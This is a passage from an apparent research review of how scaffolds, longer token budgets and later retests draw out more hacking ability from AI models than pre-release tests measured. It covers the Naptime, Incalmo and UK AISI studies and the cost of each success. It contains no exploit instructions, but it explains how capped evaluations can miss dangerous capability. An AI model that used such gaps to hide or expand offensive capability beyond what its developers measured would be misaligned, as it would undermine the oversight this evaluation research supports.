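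By November the backlog was much larger, though its size is disputed. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which showed that Anthropic had sent only 5,087 of the findings to maintainers and that developers had patched 629 of those, or about one in eight. Outside security companies had examined only about 17% of all the findings, so the total includes an unknown number of false alarms.

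Fuzzing caused a milder version of the same problem. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 vulnerabilities that fuzzing researchers had claimed credit for and found that developers had ignored 20% of them, including some in projects abandoned years earlier. Developers who received a fuzzer's list of crashes could at least expect most of the fixes to be simple, as they were in Exiv2.

One response is to filter the reports before developers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Models can also help write the repairs. Anthropic says businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Those businesses were fixing their own code with their own staff, whereas many open-source projects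 depend on volunteers.

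## How much the scaffold changes results when the model stays the same

The most direct way to look for latent hacking skill is to run the same model in two scaffolds and compare the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international group of experts, notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to draw more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. Some published comparisons show no gain, while the largest gain was from 3 successes out of 40 to 37 out of 40. The gain depends largely on how much the plain set-up handicapped the model and how much expertise the better one supplied.

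### Early results, 2023–2024

By 2023 researchers had many techniques for getting more out of a finished model, but had tested them on different benchmarks, which made them hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without it would have taken five times as much computing power in training, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, similar to the range UK AISI cites.

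One scaffold has the model try several ways of writing a program and learn from its failures. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming test. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold improved the score more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. But the scaffold also used about 80 times as much compute on each problem.

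These figures are a weak guide to hacking. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers on subjects such as mathematics and programming, and do not have high confidence in any single estimate. Only one of the three scaffolds in their summary had enough data for a number, so most of the gains came from other techniques, such as better prompts and further training. The scale also can't be used when the unaided model fails the task completely, because there is no baseline score to compare with.

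Google's Project Naptime (Glazunov and Brand, 2024) measured hacking directly. In the original CyberSecEval 2 test, the model received a program's source code and had to reply at once with an input, without writing out any reasoning. Naptime let models reason, run code and see the results. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original test with more attempts, which helps separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of extra attempts.

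With 20 attempts at each buffer-overflow task, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% in the original set-up and 100% in Naptime. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 2% to 99%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rose only from 19% to 21%. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to use several tools in a row without a mistake. The smaller models also did worse because they weren't told that the program contained a flaw to exploit. Adding a sentence about the flaw raised the small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 26% to as much as 72%.

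Naptime's other headline result, a rise from 24% to 76% on more advanced memory flaws, combines several changes. The 24% was the previous top score, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16%. Without Naptime's scaffold, a more sensitive crash check raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 32%, and allowing 20 attempts raised it to 42%. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the test programs had an unintended shortcut to a crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% in 20 attempts without Naptime and 55% with it. The scaffold therefore added 23 percentage points, less than half of the headline gain. With only one attempt it added six points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it.

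*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar jump on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students. The team, from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 95% of the puzzles it attempted, compared with the 29%, 40% and 72% that earlier teams reported. But the 29% came from Google's Gemini 1.0 and the 40% from GPT-4, and the teams did not all use the same puzzles. Palisade left out 15 of the original 100, mostly because they needed online resources that were no longer available.

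Palisade's own tests allow a fairer comparison. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 remaining puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. With Palisade's scaffold, it solved 79 in five attempts. The 95% result, 81 puzzles, used the stronger o1-preview for planning. The improvements were ordinary, such as more turns, preinstalled software, a planning step and having the model write out its reasoning before acting. In tests that removed a single improvement, the system solved three to eight fewer puzzles. A more elaborate scaffold that explored several approaches in parallel did no better.

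Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Palisade's agent occasionally submitted the answer to a different puzzle, and when the researchers told it to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, so they may have been easy. Nine lucky or remembered answers would not explain a gain of 36 puzzles. However, a model could also have remembered methods, which this check would not detect.

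### Hacking tests since 2025

The largest gain comes from Incalmo, a system built mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested it on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 computers each. They counted a network as a success if the model reached at least one important machine or file in any of five trials. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 networks when given a command line and instructions that an expert had helped write, and on 37 when it used Incalmo. Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost at most $15 in model usage.

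In Incalmo, the model plans by choosing broad tasks, and conventional software carries them out and keeps track of what it has learned. This division matters because, on the ten networks that Singer and colleagues analysed in detail, models in the plain set-up correctly carried out only 1–30% of the necessary tasks.

Only part of the skill was latent in the model, because much of it came from the conventional software. When Singer and colleagues removed the broad tasks and had ten models choose from 19 simpler actions, none succeeded on any of the ten networks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every task itself, it failed on all three networks they tried. But the model contributed something too, since an established attack simulator with over 1,000 actions and no language model also largely failed. The model's contribution was apparently planning, which even small models could do.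 Each of the ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks when it used Incalmo.

The rise from 3 to 37 is therefore a fair measure of what Sonnet 4 can do for someone who has Incalmo, which its developers have published, but a poor measure of the model's hidden ability. The result applies only to networks with known flaws and no active defenders. Even under those conditions, Incalmo captured everything of value on only nine networks.

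*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) started with an existing scaffold around a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and allowed only improvements that used no human help and no stronger model. The computing budget was equivalent to eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The system's success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles rose from 58% to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

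The most effective change was having the model revise its own instructions after each failure, which worked better than simply trying again. Because the model received no outside hacking knowledge, this is better evidence of latent skill than Incalmo's much larger gain. The comparison still favours the improved system, since the 58% baseline was for a single attempt. An attacker who can't start over after a failure would also gain much less from a budget this small. Wei and colleagues also trained the model further on 33 of its own successful runs, which improved results but changed the model itself.

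Palisade also invited outsiders to build agents for two hacking competitions in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that seven AI agents solved 14 to 19 of the 20 puzzles in the first competition. In the second, which had 62 puzzles, the best of four agents solved 20 and the others solved five, three and two. Teams could choose their own models, so these differences don't measure the effect of scaffolds alone.

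Development effort predicted results poorly in the competitions. One team spent about 500 hours on its agent and another spent 17, but both solved 19 puzzles in the first event. The agent that had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF came last among the AI agents in both competitions. In the second, about two thirds of the puzzles required contact with another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds were not designed for. An evaluator who had used only Palisade's agents could easily have attributed failures to a lack of skill when the agents lacked the necessary connection.

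In CyberGym, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored similarly in all four scaffolds they tried, although two were designed for general programming and two for capture-the-flag puzzles. Each scaffold cost about $2 a task on average. Scores varied much more between models. In one fixed scaffold, the best of eleven models solved 17.9% of the tasks and three specialised programming models solved 2% or less.

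Each of the four scaffolds solved about 9% of the tasks, and together they solved 18.4% because they succeeded on partly different ones. If their successes had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been about 31%, so some tasks were probably easier for all four. Wang and colleagues do not report running one scaffold four times, which would help show how much of the combined gain came from repeated attempts alone.

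### Controlled comparisons outside hacking

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks such as web research and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference between scaffolds. On the harder questions, it scored 56% in a simple loop of thinking and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only about six points.

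The 28-point gain for Opus is uncertain. A fault in Anthropic's service cut short many of Opus's runs in the two more structured scaffolds. Starace's figure leaves those runs out, and counting them as failures reduces the gain to 14 points. The simple scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor. The two structured scaffolds shared a set of tools and helped Opus about equally, so the tools could account for much of the gain.

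More structure can also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, scored 23% on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan before acting, about half its score in its best scaffold. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best score on the harder questions in that same scaffold.

The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of AI's recent practical progress came from commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. It criticises METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, for testing them without these tools, using a scaffold that is "almost certainly worse".

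METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests that claim. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR compared Claude Code with a simple scaffold of its own, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both, and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the role of chance. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex did better than another of METR's scaffolds in only 14.5% of the samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR had also seen no major improvement in several earlier checks, the first in April 2025.

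These tools may still help in ordinary use, where a person checks the work and gives further instructions. Nobody did this in METR's tests, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help as if a user were present. METR also thinks that minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might improve both tools moderately. METR compared two working scaffolds, so its result shows little about how much either one adds to a bare model.

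### The gains side by side

The table includes only comparisons that kept the main model fixed, so it leaves out the two competitions. The "plain" column gives the simpler or lower-scoring set-up, which in most of the studies already included some tools.

| Study | Model and task | Plain score | Scaffolded score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, 20 attempts | 20% | 100% | Room to reason, tools, feedback |
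| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-3.5 Turbo, buffer overflows, 20 attempts | 19% | 21% | The same |
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, advanced memory flaws without the shortcut, 20 attempts | 32% | 55% | The same |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, high-school hacking puzzles | 43 of 85 (ten attempts) | 79 of 85 (five attempts) | More turns, more software, planning |
| Singer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, simulated networks | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 | Conventional software carried out the plan |
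| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, high-school hacking puzzles | 58% (one attempt) | Above 81% (repeated attempts) | The model revised its own instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, known flaws in real software | About 9% (best scaffold) | 18.4% (four scaffolds combined) | Four scaffolds instead of one |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, harder general tasks | 56% | 84% | Division of roles, different tools |
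| Starace | GPT-5.5, harder general tasks | About 76% | 82% | A written plan, different tools |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, mostly software tasks | – | No significant difference | Commercial coding tools |

The biggest gains came where the plain set-up lacked something the model needed. GPT-4 Turbo at first could not test its answers, and Sonnet 4 lacked reliable software to carry out its plans. The differences were generally smaller where both scaffolds already let the model run commands and use the results, as in METR's tests. GPT-5.5's improvement on ExploitBench with both a coding tool and automatic reminders is a partial exception.

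### Whether the comparisons are fair

A scaffold may look better because it uses more computing power. In Naptime, each attempt could take up to 16 steps, while the original test allowed a single reply. Wang and colleagues kept the average cost roughly equal, and METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both scaffolds. Both found little difference in average results between scaffolds. METR then gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and its result barely changed.

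Extra computing power can't explain every gain, though. In Starace's study, the simple scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at the harder questions, while the two structured ones averaged nine and six. Incalmo and the plain set-up had the same number of trials and the same time limit.

Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks is a subtler problem, and NAAIMES warns against it. Turtayev and colleagues did this for several weeks. Wei and colleagues set aside 54 puzzles for developing new workflows and training the model, and reported results on a separate 36.

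*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested 14 models in 80 configurations on 15 hacking tasks and found that small changes in the prompt or environment could alter the results considerably. It argues that regulators should therefore consider only a model's best configuration, and it scores each model on each task using the configuration that performed best on that task.

That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do, but it can also reward luck. Suppose five configurations are equally good and each succeeds half the time. With ten runs of each, the best of the five will score 68% on average. An evaluator who wants an unbiased success rate for the winning configuration has to run it again. (The successes themselves are still real, so they remain evidence that the model can do the task.)

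Leaked answers could inflate the scores of both scaffolds in a comparison, so they don't necessarily exaggerate the gain. They would if the better scaffold gave the model more chances to recall or look up an answer. The GAIA answers that Starace used are public, and every scaffold in the study had some form of web access.

Wang and colleagues checked CyberGym for training-data leaks by comparing each model's success on flaws made public before and after its training data ended. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the model had only eight successes on newer flaws, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The other three models checked did about as well on newer flaws as on older ones.

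### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

A better model might need less help, because it makes fewer mistakes and recovers from more of them, but it might also make better use of the tools it gets. Davidson and colleagues found some evidence for both. Asking a model to reason step by step usually helped larger models more, but the gains were smaller for newer models on different tests.

The gain from a scaffold can shrink when developers build its technique into the model. Reasoning models now work through a problem step by step without a special prompt. In CyberGym, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its success rate from 7.7% to 22.0% with the same scaffold. Starace switched off reasoning for all models, so scaffolds that made the models plan may have helped more than they would in normal use.

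Gains measured in percentage points also shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose a scaffold quadruples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that starts at 50% would rise to 80%, a gain of 30 points. One that starts at 95% would rise to just under 99%, a gain of about four points, although the scaffold helps both equally when measured by odds. A benchmark that models have nearly mastered therefore can't show whether scaffolds have stopped mattering. Very weak models also gain fewer points than those in the middle, since one that starts at 5% would rise only to about 17%.

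Starace's results fit this pattern in part. Stronger Anthropic models depended less on the scaffold for the easier questions, but not for the harder ones. Excluding the faulty runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the easier questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The developer seems to matter too, since GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive to the scaffold than Opus on the harder questions.

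Hacking tests also give mixed results. The weaker of the two OpenAI models in Naptime could hardly use the better tools, while in Incalmo even small models did well because conventional software handled the difficult execution. AISLE's simple scanner also requires little of a model at each step, and it let a very cheap one find real flaws. A scaffold that removes work from the model can help weak models most, but one that offers powerful tools may help only models that can use them.

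A direct test would run models from several different years in the same plain and improved scaffolds, on hacking tasks that none of the models had come close to mastering. Naptime comes closest to this, with two generations of OpenAI models. On buffer overflows, the scaffold raised the newer model's score by 80 points and the older model's by two.

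## How much longer runs reveal

The simplest way to elicit more capability is to let a model work longer, which takes money but no knowledge of hacking. Evaluators usually cap the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, because long runs are expensive and a shared cap makes scores comparable. The cap mattered little when models lost track of their work and got stuck early, but since late 2025 it has hidden some of what new models can do on hacking tasks.

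### Runs of 50 million tokens

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular from March 2026. Each organisation ran part of its private hacking tests with far higher limits than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs that long produce more text than a model can take in at once, so both scaffolds condensed the earlier history along the way.

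Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of UK AISI's tasks. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Older models also gained from longer runs, but less.

The 8% probably amounts to only five or six tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later UK AISI paper that reuses these data, puts the suite at 71 tasks, with five attempts at each. It also reports that all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens was enough to count as improving.

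A 50-million-token attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's costs were under $1 for easy tasks and about $20 for most hard ones, though a few came close to $100. At $10 an attempt, testing one model on the whole suite would cost about $3,600. An evaluator with many models to test would pay that for each one, while an attacker with one target pays only for the attempts on that target.

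UK AISI can't say precisely how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a long run comes largely from the model. During 2025, success on Irregular's hardest private tasks rose from almost nothing to about 60%. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* attributes this rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data and better scaffolds.

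Even so, these results are cleaner evidence of latent skill than most of the scaffold comparisons, because a larger budget adds no hacking knowledge.

### The shape of the curve

UK AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a model succeeds at a rate *s*₀ with budget *B*₀ and gains *g* points per doubling, its success rate with a budget *B* is

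*s*(*B*) = *s*₀ + *g* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀)

This can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100%.

In UK AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The table fills in the values between, using an invented price of 50 cents per million tokens and assuming that every attempt uses its full budget.

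| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $1 |
| 4 million | 10% | $2 |
| 8 million | 16% | $4 |
| 16 million | 21% | $8 |
| 32 million | 27% | $16 |
| 50 million | 30% | $25 |

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it succeeds on 20% of these tasks. An evaluator who caps each attempt at 2 million tokens would report 5%, well below the threshold. But the model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens, so anyone willing to pay $7 an attempt instead of $1 would have a model that the developer considers dangerous.

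The curve probably has this shape because tasks vary so much in length. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though with a lot of variation. If the lengths of tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget brings about the same number of further tasks within reach. (The exponential cost of fuzzing has a similar explanation.)

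Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why compute spending can rise. A model may spend more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task, or it may be doing larger tasks that would also cost more with human labour. In the second case, failure under a tight compute cap is weak evidence that the model lacks skill, because nobody could have done the task with so little work.

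### What a cap of 2.5 million tokens has hidden

UK AISI still caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when tracking progress. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do. The institute keeps the cap to make results comparable and because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for the suite to measure them.

In May 2026, the suite had six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time as well.

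The token cap greatly affects estimated time horizons. UK AISI defines a model's time horizon on hacking tasks as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In its July analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is shaky because, in May, the longest task in the suite was only 12 hours. A better-supported example is a recent model whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

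A fixed token cap can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

### Two simulated networks

Most of these tasks are separate puzzles. UK AISI has also tested longer runs on two cyber ranges, where a model must carry out steps in sequence. One range involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

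Progress again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and UK AISI saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps on the company network. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

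Changing the model had a larger effect than increasing the token budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, averaged 9.8. The newer model got nearly six times as far on the same budget, while increasing the budget tenfold multiplied progress by at most 1.6. This supports the view that the model matters most, although GPT-4o was a much weaker starting point than most evaluators would choose today.

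A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole company-network attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. According to UK AISI, no model has done so with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped runs below that level would have reported that no model could finish the attack.

Not every model kept improving as budgets grew. McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on the company network and found that three were still improving at the largest budgets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off partway through the task, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high but not perfect average. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has reached its limit or that little of the task is left.

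### What a success costs

An attacker cares about price as well as success rate. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c* / *p*. METR (2026) calls this quantity "cost-of-pass" when it is measured for a single task.

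The cost per success is very high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt runs out of money before it succeeds. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts finish, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong or were never going to work. UK AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports an example from outside hacking. Doubling a tight budget raised a model's success rate from almost zero to about half and cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen.

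*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports results that show the rising part of the curve on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks. With a cap of $0.80 per attempt, the cheap open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the tasks at $1.03 per solved task. With a cap of $2.10, it solved 86% at $1.45. Raising the cap added about $18 to the total cost and four solved tasks, so each additional solved task cost about $4.60, well above the $1.45 average.

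UK AISI suggests that evaluators look for the token budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid paying for unproductive tokens. This is a sensible way to find the most economical way to run an attack, but it can badly underestimate what a model can do. In the invented example above, the cost per success is $20 at 2 million tokens, about $18 at 3 million, and $83 at 50 million. An evaluator who chose 3 million tokens would report a success rate of 8%, far below the 20% threshold, even though an attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from one success would gladly pay $83.

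Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how much failed runs can add to the cost of finding a flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in a search of a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the fairer figure for someone who wanted only that flaw.

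The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per finding was probably a few hundred dollars, not counting the cost of checking them. The other findings were less serious than the 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic pointed different runs at different files, so part of the $20,000 went to searching files that did not contain the flaw. A scaffold that chose files better could have lowered the cost even with the same model.

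### One long run or many short ones

In an invented example, a budget of 50 million tokens per task allows either one long attempt or 25 short attempts of 2 million tokens each. The long attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and each short attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If every task offered the same 5% chance and the short attempts were independent, 25 of them would solve about 72% of the tasks. If the short attempts instead always solve the same 5% of tasks and never the others, repeating them still solves only 5%, and the long attempt is much better.

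In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended programming and research problems. They scored each agent's best solution so far and compared continuing a run with starting a new one.

The comparison uses Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If ten independent attempts compete against one, and all are equally good on average, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins at odds of ten to one. Fresh attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents at first improved faster than this within a single run, but on the combined results all eventually improved more slowly, and starting again would then have been a better use of the tokens.

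Liu and colleagues then split 100 million tokens among three runs on one packing puzzle. This did 264 points better than a single long run, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and 355 points better than ten short runs. Runs on this puzzle could therefore be too short as well as too long.

McFadyen and colleagues found that the best way to divide a budget among runs also depends on the model. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, ten shorter runs solved 72% on average, against 66% for one long run with the same total budget, but Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the long run. They didn't make this comparison for hacking tasks, so it is unclear how much more UK AISI would have achieved by dividing its 50 million tokens differently.

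### Where longer runs stop helping

The strongest evidence against steady gains comes from METR's software tasks. METR gave OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used at the time. Tokens beyond the first 5 million brought only a modest benefit, and METR concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to gain from more tokens.

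McFadyen and colleagues found something similar on SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark. Raising the token budget from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points, but 16 million was already at the high end of the typical range for this benchmark. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two findings are compatible if most of the gain comes early.

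METR is less certain about the general limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a METR researcher writing as joelbkr recalls that staff expected results on a set of AI research tasks to level off as they added attempts, but the results never did. Single attempts typically did level off, but a scaffold could get around this by starting new attempts and keeping the best one.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that returns diminish and performance plateaus past a certain number of tokens. A logarithmic curve also has diminishing returns per token, so the disagreement is about the plateau. MIRI's evidence comes from other benchmarks, and UK AISI thinks longer runs help most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code and many hacking tasks.

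Extra tokens also help little if the model has chosen the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested an agent that trains other models and found that, on harder problems, the agent used the extra tokens to refine its original strategy instead of looking for a better one. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 likewise stopped improving half an hour into a six-hour limit.

Even within hacking, the gains from a larger budget vary by model and task. When Kassianik and colleagues raised the spending cap on Cybench from $0.80 to $2.10, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 gained only three because it already solved nearly everything under the lower cap. On a set of defensive tasks that involved investigating intrusions from security logs, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 added less than one point.

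A model that runs out of tokens on a task may not have succeeded with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to its success rate.

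## Whether tests before release have set the estimate too low

Developers usually publish an assessment of a model's hacking ability when they release it, and outsiders then have months to find out what else the model can do. If they get the same model to do much more, the assessment was too low. Good comparisons are scarce because most testers have moved on to a newer model by the time somebody builds a better scaffold. Many later surprises therefore also involve a new model or task, which makes them weaker evidence of hidden skill than they seem.

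### Old models tested again

The cleanest retest used puzzle games rather than hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, when it ran in the benchmark's official scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled when the company switched on two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed the history. In one game where no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the settings on.

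OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. Anyone who relied on the official result would have blamed the model's reasoning for a low score caused by the scaffold's poor memory.

In hacking, the nearest equivalent is still Project Naptime's retest of GPT-4 Turbo, but the low score there came from a public benchmark, not from OpenAI's release assessment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published an assessment in which the model was about as good as its predecessor, o3, at capture-the-flag tasks and could not complete any of OpenAI's cyber-range scenarios unaided. Irregular, which also tested the model for OpenAI, concluded that it "falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach but did not pursue it, in some cases because it rated the approach as unlikely to work.

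About a week later, XBOW, which sells automated security testing, published very different results. In *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) report that XBOW's system passed 79% of the company's internal tests with GPT-5, up from 55% with a mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. When XBOW repeated a live demonstration on real targets, the system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

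XBOW kept its scaffold and changed the model, so despite the title, the figures don't show how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. They do cast doubt on the idea that GPT-5 was no better than o3. The two models looked equal in OpenAI's tests, but GPT-5 apparently did far better in XBOW's system, where XBOW had got little out of o3. Some of the skill also came from XBOW, whose scaffold includes custom tools and a coordinator that draws on its staff's security expertise.

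OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds because better scaffolding "could substantially increase observed performance". The warning was sound, but it didn't include an estimate of how large the increase might be.

XBOW's later work suggests that more effort would not have been enough for every older model to do well. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that Albert Ziegler of XBOW finds cheap models can now overtake expensive ones if they get more time. Half a year earlier, Ziegler says, an open-source model on a long task "would just get lost". In the same round of tests, GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the target's source code than GPT-5 did with it.

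Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on current, real software and devices. Its later report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, puts the figure at 34 of 226. If Irregular only added challenges in between, 29 were new, and the 15 extra successes could have come from those, from the original challenges, or from both. Only extra successes on the original challenges would show that the first test missed successes the model was capable of. Irregular doesn't explain the difference. On its other suites, the model's average scores fell slightly, for example from 91% to 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, so a second test does not always find more.

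FrontierCyber also showed that GPT-5.5 could already find the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* dates the benchmark to late June 2026, about two months after GPT-5.5 came out, so OpenAI's release tests for GPT-5.5 could not have included it.

An Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes comes closer to isolating the scaffold's effect. Agents running on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 searched 15 open-source projects. Agents that worked separately found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 using 27 million. A fourfold increase in tokens would not normally produce nearly thirteen times as many findings, so sharing information probably helped. But Anthropic assigned the separate agents to the projects' core directories, which may have kept them away from easier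 flaws elsewhere.

Some apparent retests are of a newer model with the same name. Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's company-network attack in three of ten attempts at first, and later in six of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* attributes the second result to a newer version of the model, so the increase is not evidence that the first test missed anything.

### A model that outgrew its tests

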